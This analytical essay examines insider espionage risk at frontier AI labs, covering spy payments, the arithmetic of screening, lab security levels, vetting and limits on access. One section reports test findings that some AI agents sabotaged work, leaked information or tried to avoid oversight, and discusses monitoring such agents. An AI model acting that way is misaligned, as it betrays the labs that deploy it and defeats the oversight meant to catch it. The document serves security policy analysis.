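Ames, one of the four, began spying in April 1985 and received about $2.5 million before his arrest nearly nine years later, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). His CIA salary was less than $70,000 a year. He betrayed virtually every Soviet source he knew of, and US officials believed he had caused the death or imprisonment of a number of them.

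The KGB had once paid only $3,000 for the technical manual of an American spy satellite, according to The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens*. In November 1983 a senior KGB official told officers abroad to make "bolder use of material incentives", and Ames came forward 17 months later. Services can evidently change what they pay quickly when they want something badly enough.

The best-documented payment to a company engineer comes from a case about wind turbine software. Dejan Karabasevic ran the automation engineering department at the Austrian subsidiary of American Superconductor, whose software controlled turbines made by the Chinese company Sinovel. In February 2011 a Sinovel manager emailed him a contract worth 11 million renminbi (about $1.7 million) for work until June 2017. The contract would roughly double his pay, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's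 *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. Nine days after the email, he secretly copied the source code.

Karabasevic probably received very little of the $1.7 million. An Austrian prosecutor's spokesman told the trade publication Recharge that Karabasevic had admitted taking about €15,000 ($20,500) for the data. In September 2011 an Austrian court sentenced him to 12 months in jail, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*.

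The damage far exceeded either sum. American Superconductor lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. A US court put the company's losses at more than $550 million, over 300 times the value of the contract. Sinovel denied buying the technology and argued there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, but an American jury convicted the company in 2018. The Chinese government owned part of Sinovel, though nothing in the public case suggests an intelligence service was involved.

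#### The fee and the operation

The fee is usually a small part of the cost of running a spy. Ames received about $280,000 a year, but the KGB also needed officers to meet him in Washington, Vienna, Bogotá and Caracas, and analysts to use what he brought. A fee like his would take about 3% of the budget in one of RAND's routine state operations, which have $10 million for a year, or roughly 6% if the fee had doubled with inflation.

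The fee can be much smaller than that. From 1997 to 2008, James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer who later returned to work for the Pentagon, wrote about 30 papers for a contact in China, some of them containing classified information. He earned between $800 and $1,500 for each, or at most about $45,000 over 11 years. The go-between, a Louisiana businessman named Tai-Shen Kuo, also paid for a second Pentagon source's trips to Las Vegas. Kuo sent the material to China through a courier who travelled between New Orleans and Beijing, which probably cost more than Fondren's fees.

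A foreign service could therefore pay an AI researcher ten times what Ames got without greatly changing its budget. Sinovel's theft cost even less because the company already worked with the engineer and needed only a few of its staff to deal with him.

### What carries over to AI labs

High pay should make researchers less tempted by money. Judging by Sinovel's offer, Karabasevic earned about $140,000 a year, so doubling his pay was cheap. Doubling the pay of a researcher who earns $1 million would cost $1 million a year, and the researcher would risk prison and a great deal of future income by accepting. A state could easily afford this, but many researchers would have little use for the extra money. However, labs also depend on contractors, technicians and assistants who earn far less, and some well-paid people have debts. Herbig found reports of debt problems for a third of the 209 spies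 she studied.

Grievance carries over better, because it depends on how people feel their employer has treated them. An AI lab can give some employees enormous wealth and fame and leave others feeling that someone else took the credit. American Superconductor's chief executive thought that Sinovel's money was the deciding factor, but Karabasevic's messages, which prosecutors showed in court, suggest that he was also angry with the company. GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) quotes him as saying he felt "like a loser" and that those laughing at him would stop when he left. In 16 of Herbig's cases, a conflict at work or with another person seems to have been the immediate trigger.

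The best atomic spies were committed communists who acted out of belief. No foreign government now has that kind of following among Western scientists, which should make ideological recruits harder to find. But attachment to a country can also motivate people to spy. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who was born in China and grew up in Taiwan, took home some 300,000 pages from his employer over about two decades. He wrote to a Chinese contact that he regretted not having contributed anything to "the Motherland". A researcher might also come to believe that no single company or country should control AGI, and that giving its secrets to a rival would make the world safer.

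Vanity may matter more at AI labs than it did in most of the government offices Herbig studied. Scientists normally build a reputation by publishing, which labs increasingly prevent. A foreign institute that offers an audience, a title and respectful questions could appeal to someone whose best work is secret. Chung travelled to China to lecture on aircraft, came home from one trip with eight pages of questions, and supplied 27 volumes of engineering manuals in response.

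Intelligence services would not need to adapt romantic recruitment to use it against AI labs. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US military's Pacific headquarters, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information for what she said was her research. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name. Reporters called it a honey trap, but prosecutors never charged or named her, and it is not publicly known whether she worked for an intelligence service.

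Herbig's figures are probably a worse guide to pressure on relatives abroad than to any other motive. Coercion almost disappears from her data after the 1970s. She attributes this partly to the fall of the Iron Curtain, behind which communist governments could threaten the families of people in the West, and partly to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail harder. But she counted only American citizens, and a foreign citizen at a lab may have parents living under the government that wants the lab's secrets. Someone pressured this way is a victim before becoming a danger, and will be far more likely to ask the lab for help if it does not treat having family abroad as grounds for suspicion.

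#### Dissent is not espionage

In 2026 several researchers resigned from frontier labs over safety and publicly criticised their former employers. Such people behave quite differently from recruited insiders, though their discontent might look like a warning sign to a security officer who had read about disgruntled spies. Critics who resign give up their access and draw attention to themselves, while a spy needs to keep the job and avoid attention. A whistleblower who takes evidence of danger to a regulator or a journalist may break a confidentiality agreement, but is trying to inform the public or the authorities rather than a foreign intelligence service.

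Herbig's study blurs this distinction by counting people who leaked to the press as a type of spy, because American prosecutors have used the same laws against them. In the recent group, seven of the 77 recorded attempts to pass on information were disclosures within the United States, usually to journalists. A lab that copied those categories would classify its critics as a security threat. Employees would have reason to hide their doubts, and managers would lose the chance to settle a grievance before it turned into something worse.

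### The arithmetic of screening

Each of these motives is far more common than spying. Many people have debts, resent their managers or fall in love with foreigners, but almost none of them become spies. This is a problem for any screening method, even a very accurate one.

Suppose that 5,000 people have access to a lab's secrets and that five of them are recruited insiders. A check catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average it will catch 4.5 of the five spies. It will also flag 5% of the 4,995 innocent people, or about 250. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore

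4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 249.75) = 1.8%

The lab has 254 suspects, of whom four or five are guilty, and the check cannot tell it which ones. The result depends heavily on how many people have access and how many of them are spies:

| Case | People with access | Spies | People flagged | Spies among them | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5,000 | 5 | 254 | 4.5 | 1.8% |
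| Twice as many spies | 5,000 | 10 | 259 | 9 | 3.5% |
| Access limited to 200 | 200 | 1 | 11 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| Dean's estimate for December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 117 | 18 | 15% |

If a foreign government spent enough to double the number of spies, the check would flag only four or five more people. The number of innocent people it flags would vary by about 15 either way by chance, so the lab would not notice the increase in its screening results and could miss a sudden shift in the foreign service's priorities.

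Limiting access to 200 people would cut the number of suspects from 254 to 11, so the lab could investigate each one properly. But the better odds that a flagged person is guilty depend on the assumption that one of the 200 is a spy. If spies were spread evenly through the staff, a group of 200 would contain 0.2 spies on average, and a flagged person would be no more likely to be guilty than before. The assumption is reasonable, because a foreign service would probably concentrate on the people who know the most. Even without it, the lab would have far fewer people to watch and fewer who could betray its secrets.

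#### Real checks are worse

No known test catches 90% of spies while wrongly flagging only 5% of other people. The most thorough study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), considered a workforce of 10,000 with 20 serious security violators and assumed a polygraph more accurate than any likely to exist. A test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. At the same rates, the lab with 5,000 staff and five spies would have about 800 suspects, only one in 200 of them a spy.

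The Council found that the rarity of spies matters much more than the accuracy of the test. A given test produces about 1,000 times as many false alarms for each guilty person caught when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are. A polygraph may therefore help detectives who already have a few good suspects but be nearly useless for screening a whole workforce. Screening questions also have to be general, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, and honest people may be unsure how to answer.

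An agency can set a polygraph test so that hardly anyone fails, and several seemed to be doing this when the Council studied them. Such a test may still deter people who believe it works, but it will miss most spies. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other precautions. The US Energy Department, which had commissioned the study, later cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Limiting access to 200 people applies the same remedy on a smaller scale.

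False alarms would be especially damaging to an AI lab. Investigating each of the 250 innocent people for two weeks would keep about ten investigators busy for a year. Researchers who came under suspicion could leave for a competitor within days, and others might refuse to join. If its best people left, the lab could lose more know-how than a spy would have taken.

A second check on the flagged group would reduce the problem. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 16 suspects, four of them spies. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because a nervous but honest person may do badly on both checks and a trained spy may pass both. The second check is much more useful if it draws on a different kind of evidence, such as computer logs or unexplained wealth.

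#### What the Ames case adds

Ames passed his first CIA polygraph in 1962 and began spying 23 years later, so no check at hiring, however accurate, could have caught him. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that he kept passing polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means. He had bought a new Jaguar and paid cash for a $540,000 house.

The CIA already had much of the other relevant information, but it was scattered. The security office had a file on Aldrich Ames's drunkenness but seems not to have shared it with his supervisors. He had once left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. Some colleagues knew about his relationship with a Colombian diplomat, which he had failed to report. In 1983, despite all this, the agency put him in charge of the branch that looked for security problems in its Soviet operations.

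Ames's drinking was weak evidence that he was a spy. He told the Senate committee's chairman that other officers had much worse drinking problems, and as far as anyone knows most of them were not spies. His house was much better evidence, since few honest officials could have paid for it in cash. But Herbig found reports of unexplained wealth for only 44 of the 209 spies she studied, and an AI researcher on a very large salary could easily hide a bribe.

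Some of the most damaging spies were caught through information from the country they spied for. A Russian source exposed Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. AI labs have no agents inside foreign intelligence services, so they may depend on a government warning to find the most careful spies on their staff, as Twitter reportedly did.

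### AI agents with authorised access

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat AI agents as insiders. The agents have authorised access to sensitive systems, and in tests some models have sabotaged work, leaked information or tried to avoid oversight. Yet most official rules on insiders apply only to people. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to test agents before giving them access, monitor them continuously and limit what they can do. Graves adds that agencies should recheck a model periodically, as they do with cleared staff. Pistillo and colleagues are right about access, but they go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by humans. An AI agent has no debts or relatives to exploit, and investigators can copy it and test it thousands of times. Flaws are also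 less independent among agents than among staff, because 1,000 copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw, so a single update could take a lab from no untrustworthy agents to 1,000.

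## Lab security, hiring and vetting

### How the labs would fare against a state

Security assessments that the Financial Times described on 4 December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out criminal gangs but not a capable foreign government. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Each level corresponds to one of RAND's attacker levels, which describe the size of an operation.

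| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and lone insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state services on most routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states on most of their top-priority operations |

A lab just below SL3 can't reliably stop an employee who steals for private gain, and an insider recruited by a state also has its money and planning. The levels measure only how well a lab protects its model weights, so a lab could reach SL4 and still lose its training methods if an employee described them in conversation.

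Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, said that to improve their security the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Gekker and colleagues also want hardware that protects weights while a model is running, and tamper-resistant modules to store them in. They expect SL5 to take at least five years, with government and industry both paying throughout.

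Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for its most capable models, and that no frontier developer's was. The report also put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. This forecast is about both kinds of attacker.

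Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' security spending doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By the October update, it had built prototype isolated environments and was running its normal work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had put off the accompanying physical security, but planned to start running some models in isolation soon.

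According to the same roadmap, Anthropic's systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If SL5 takes five years from 2026, the labs would reach it around 2031. For about four years, they would have systems that could do AI research on their own but no defences built to withstand a state's top-priority operations.

### Interviews, a ranking and a guess

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, similarly concluded that China could steal from or sabotage any existing AI data centre. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed lab researchers, data-centre operators and national security officials, and toured a data centre with former special-forces soldiers who knew how to attack such places. They also heard of an attack in which someone stole intellectual property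 from a leading American company's AI data centre.

Interviews like these are a good way to find security weaknesses, since guards and engineers often know about them, but are poor evidence of how often anyone exploits those weaknesses. Gladstone's sources were mostly anonymous, and people who worry about security are more likely to agree to talk about it. The public account of the theft names neither the victim nor the thief. Gladstone also advises governments on AI threats, so it benefits when officials take those threats seriously.

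Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior experts to draw up a list of possible priorities, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored them for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each one would be. The workshop participants gave the top rank to a national deterrence strategy, meaning clear government policies to discourage states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second.

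Putting deterrence first makes sense if the labs can't keep a state out, because the government can still punish a state that steals from them. But the government first has to discover the theft and work out who ordered it, which is especially hard when the thief is an employee with permission to see the material. Deterrence should therefore work better against hackers than against recruited insiders, and might push a foreign service towards using more insiders.

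Better vetting of lab staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Only 14 experts did the scoring, so a difference of a few places means little, but they evidently did not see background checks as the main solution.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, went further than any of them, saying in October that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. This is a personal guess, and no public evidence identifies such a spy at either company.

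His claim is also more modest than it sounds. Suppose that 2,000 people at a lab know its key secrets, as Dean estimated, and that each has the same independent chance *r* of being a spy. The chance that there is at least one spy is then 90% if

1 − (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9

This gives *r* = 0.12%, or about one person in 870, and an average of 2.3 spies. Dean's estimate was 20, nearly nine times as many. Anyone who thinks at least one researcher in 500 is compromised should be more confident than Coxon that there is at least one spy. A 90% chance of at least one spy therefore doesn't require a huge Chinese effort, and an ordinary industrial-espionage programme might be enough.

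### Ways in through other companies

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral gained access to internal Anthropic information without touching the company's research systems. The startup, founded by four former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. According to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (2026), Cathedral targeted software that Anthropic buys from other companies to manage staff, customers and IT. In less than 12 hours its AI agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

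Anthropic said the intrusion was limited and did not reach model weights or source code. eSecurity Planet reported in October that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the programme's rules, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

The messages about unreleased models and the personnel records would have interested a foreign service a good deal, even though little went wrong by RAND's scale, which concerns model weights. The messages bear directly on how close a lab is to AGI, and the records can help a service decide whom to approach. A lab that expects states to target its people should protect its salary files almost as carefully as its code.

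Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026, after an outsider's tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get a credential for its models and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, and that it was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, and there is no sign that a state was involved.

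Careful vetting of Anthropic's own employees would not have stopped this misuse, because the people involved worked for other firms. Anthropic learned of it from a tip, which suggests that its monitoring had missed several weeks of it.

### What the labs are doing

The labs have started to hire former counterintelligence and intelligence officers. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company has also recruited from the CIA, Constantin reports, citing the Financial Times. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

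AI labs have also changed their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and has separate access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These barriers would help most against the kind of eavesdropping that prosecutors allege at OpenAI, and much less against a researcher who is authorized to be in the room.

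Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment data, counted the positions related to insider risk for which the two companies were recruiting. Huxiu gave these figures in late November 2026:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

The increase is large, but both companies were growing quickly anyway, and they may not fill every job they advertise. A former Secret Service agent said the labs were still struggling to find people. Most of the jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year. If Anthropic filled all 33 at the midpoint of that range, it would spend about $12 million a year on them, which is little for such a company and well below what a determined state could spend on infiltration.

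In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, offering up to $500,000 plus shares. That person would search logs, interview employees, check suppliers and spend months on single cases. Anthropic wants its internal investigators to assess threats posed by employees and outside threats to them, so the job includes protecting staff whom a foreign intelligence service has approached.

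This hiring shows that the labs are worried about insiders, but foreign spies are only one reason. A company preparing to sell shares, or trying to keep its plans out of the press, would hire many of the same people. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley 2026), published on 1 October 2026, describes a case with no alleged foreign connection. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's security staff looked at the researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. All three deny leaking. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns".

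Whoever is right, other employees may conclude that contact with outsiders can get them fired. An investigator who hunts for spies needs staff to report odd offers from strangers, and they are less likely to do so if the same investigator also pursues people who talk to critics or journalists.

#### Executives and government help

Security teams have little power over executives. A recruiter of security staff quoted by Huxiu said that such teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. A former security chief at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, said that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership, though that figure is an impression rather than a count. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Jensen Huang's physical safety in its 2026 financial year, but bodyguards don't protect against the kind of relationship that American officials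 allege China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) arranged.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. If the complaint is fair, it matters a lot, because a lab can see its own computer logs, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know that a foreign officer has met one of the lab's engineers abroad. Rosen also wants the government to give the labs classified assessments of the threat, but a company needs employees with security clearances to receive them, and many of the people who understand its research best may not be eligible.

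### Where the researchers come from

Many leading AI researchers in America grew up abroad. The Global AI Talent Tracker, by the American think tank MacroPolo, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, up from 27% and 31% in 2019.

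Frontier labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, but The New York Times reported on the backgrounds of 11 new researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in 2025. All of them were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

Where someone earned their first degree is a poor guide to their citizenship, and an even worse guide to their loyalty. Many people who came to the United States as students are now citizens or permanent residents, and most have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. If China had a strong hold over its scientists abroad, one might expect more to have gone home.

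These numbers mean that a rule about nationality would affect a large part of the workforce.

### Deciding whom to trust

The cheapest improvement is to verify applicants' identities. North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities have used AI-generated pictures to get hired and "laptop farms" to reach their employers' systems, according to Gekker and colleagues. Meeting each new employee in person and checking original documents should stop most such applicants without losing honest ones. These checks won't stop a real researcher who agrees to help a government.

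#### Security clearances

A government clearance investigation examines much more than a commercial background check, which usually covers criminal records and past jobs. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and some mental health history. They can also consult intelligence files that no private company can see, and lying to investigators can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues suggest extending this system to sensitive jobs at AI labs.

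The law makes that difficult. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance. Clearances also protect information that the government owns or controls, and a lab's training methods belong to the lab, so the government would have to classify some of the research or get new powers from Congress. Classification would prevent cleared staff from discussing their work with uncleared colleagues, including many of the people best able to improve it.

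Clearances are also slow. A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. An AI company could release several models in that time, and a researcher with other offers would probably not wait. The cost is minor by comparison, since investigating 2,000 people would come to $20 million even at $10,000 each.

#### Tailored checks

Gekker and colleagues also propose a lighter version, in which the government would run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Non-citizens could go through it, and the research could remain unclassified. The lab might receive only a yes or no.

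Searching intelligence files looks like the most worthwhile of the vetting proposals, because it targets the evidence most specific to spying and ignores debts or unhappiness at work, which are common among honest people. However, a search can find only what an agency already knows. The proposal would also need rules about appeals, because a researcher who fails vetting on secret evidence would find it very hard to correct a mistake.

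Private employers have less freedom to vet staff than some security experts assume. Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at Verkada, recommends financial and social checks, a review of social media, regular financial checks after hiring and, if necessary, a polygraph. But the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private companies from using polygraphs to screen staff. Federal law also requires a job applicant's consent before an employer buys a background report, and restricts questions about health. Polygraphs are a poor screening tool, so the labs lose little from the ban.

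Regular checks after hiring deserve more effort than the initial check. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, would have passed any check when he joined, and only later bought a house he could not have afforded on his salary.

Gekker and colleagues support their case by citing Linwei Ding, who they say was convicted of stealing secrets for China's benefit. The judge has since thrown out that part of the verdict. Ding's case now mostly supports better file monitoring, because no investigator has publicly reported a link to a foreign service that an earlier check could have found.

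#### Limits on nationality

A lab could deny citizens of certain countries access to its most important work. Supporters point out that China can put pressure on its citizens' families and that its National Intelligence Law requires citizens to help its spies. A lab would be foolish to ignore either fact, but they don't establish how many people China has successfully pressured, and a rule based on nationality would treat every Chinese citizen as one of those people.

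American law lets employers reject applicants over their nationality or citizenship only in narrow circumstances. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. A separate law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it shares certain technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, but they don't give it a general right to reject foreigners. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly citing these controls to refuse to hire refugees and asylum recipients. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided how far export controls can justify such refusals.

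Excluding foreign citizens could lose a lab many talented, honest people. Dean estimates that 20 of the 2,000 people with access are spies. Suppose, using invented figures, that 700 of the 2,000 are foreign citizens and that 14 of the spies are among them. A foreign citizen would then be more than four times as likely to be a spy as an American. But excluding all 700 would remove 686 honest people along with the 14 spies, and leave six spies in place.

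The lab would lose about a third of its key staff. Many would take what they know to a competitor, and some might take it to China, openly giving it what it had been trying to steal. The six remaining spies would also be working at a company that believed it had just solved the problem. Hall, Greenglass and Koval, three of the four best-known spies inside the Manhattan Project, were born in the United States.

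A hiring restriction limited to a few dozen of the most sensitive jobs would do much less harm than a general one. But individually vetting every candidate for those jobs would probably still catch more spies per honest person excluded than the restriction would.

#### Faster citizenship

The opposite approach is to give trusted foreign researchers citizenship sooner. They normally need five years as permanent residents before they can apply, and people born in China or India often wait years for permanent residence because Congress limits each country's share of green cards. Until they get it, they can lose the right to stay if they lose their job. A researcher in that position may be afraid to tell an employer or the FBI about a threat from a foreign official.

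Citizenship would make immigrant researchers easier to clear, less dependent on the government they left, and more likely to stay in the country. The main security risk is that a planted agent could benefit too, so a faster route to citizenship would need its own checks. Citizenship also wouldn't protect a researcher's parent in Beijing. Letting close relatives immigrate as well might protect researchers better, although some relatives won't want to move.

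Congress would have to change the law for this to help more than a few people. A 1949 law already lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year, including family members, into the United States as permanent residents for national security reasons. A similar quota for AI researchers who had passed an investigation would cover a large share of the few hundred people who may eventually matter most.

The Manhattan Project offers some support for relying on foreigners. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a year after Italy declared war on the United States, and he remained an Italian citizen until 1944. A strict citizenship rule would have excluded him, though he was among the scientists the project most needed. But the project's openness to foreign scientists also let in the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, so the example supports hiring foreigners after careful vetting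 more than it supports admitting them easily.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the best recent evidence of how suspicion affects researchers. MIT Technology Review compiled a database of the initiative's cases and reported in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases involved a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and prosecutors had won convictions against about a quarter of the defendants. Some of the others were abroad or awaiting trial, so the conviction rate understates how many had done something wrong.

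The China Initiative affected many more people than it charged. Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

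People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many scientists who think about leaving never do. Career data are better evidence of how many left. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions found in *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024) that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left moved to China. The pandemic and better pay in China could explain part of the rise. The Carnegie figures suggest that top AI researchers were much less affected, perhaps because American companies paid them so well.

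Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied the scientists who stayed. After the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began investigating grant holders' foreign ties, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists whose partners were in other countries. This is probably partly because they lost collaborators, and may also be because they avoided certain topics.

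The effects might be different at an AI lab. University scientists faced prosecution over disclosure forms, while a lab's employees know when they join that their work is secret. But lab researchers can leave more easily than professors. If 5% of the 760 researchers of Chinese origin in a 2,000-person group left because they felt distrusted, the lab would lose 38 people, and recruiting that many would be a major success for a foreign intelligence service.

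Suspicion also damages a lab's best source of warnings. The MSS is most likely to approach Chinese and Chinese American employees, so those employees are also the most likely to be able to report its officers. They will do so only if they expect the company to help them rather than investigate them.

### Checking people or narrowing their access

A lab can also reduce its risk without deciding whom to trust, by letting fewer people see each secret. This leaves fewer people to watch and works equally well against a foreign agent, a thief or an angry employee, so the lab doesn't need to know which it faces. It also avoids most of the legal problems, provided the lab bases access on what each person's work requires.

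Gekker and colleagues want labs to use both methods, so that even cleared employees see only what they need for their jobs. They warn that very tight restrictions can slow research, drive away good people and leave a lab dependent on one or two staff. For example, an engineer who can't see how the rest of a model works may spend a week on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

Narrowing access to a lab's secrets is worthwhile if it protects more of the lab's lead than it loses by slowing research. Suppose that narrower access cuts the chance of a serious theft in the coming year from 30% to 10%, and that such a theft would shorten the lab's lead by six months. The expected benefit is 20% of six months, or 1.2 months. That is a tenth of a year, so the restrictions are worthwhile if they slow research by less than 10%. If the theft would shorten the lead by only two months, the threshold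 falls to about 3%.

Anthropic's tests of isolated environments could provide the number missing from one part of this calculation. Anthropic has good reason to keep the result private, because it would help an attacker judge which protections the company can afford. Governments could still ask for the result in confidence before deciding what to require.

Restricting access to secrets should hamper labs less as AI does more of the research, because fewer people need to know how a method works if agents write the code and run the experiments. But the agents then have access to the secrets, and a person who can instruct them may be able to get information that the person's own file permissions would block, so limits on employees have to cover the agents working for them too.

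Labs can also monitor what staff do. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have complete records of its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and models. This should produce better evidence than a background check, because copying unneeded files is much rarer than having debts or foreign relatives. In the Ding case, such monitoring would have had about a year to detect the copying. However, it could make every employee feel watched, and it would not record someone describing a memorised method to a friend.

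Restricting access also does not remove what people already know. California, where most of the labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. If a lab limited access to 200 people, a much larger number of current and former staff would still remember how it trained its earlier models. A foreign intelligence service could approach any of them for as long as those methods remained useful.
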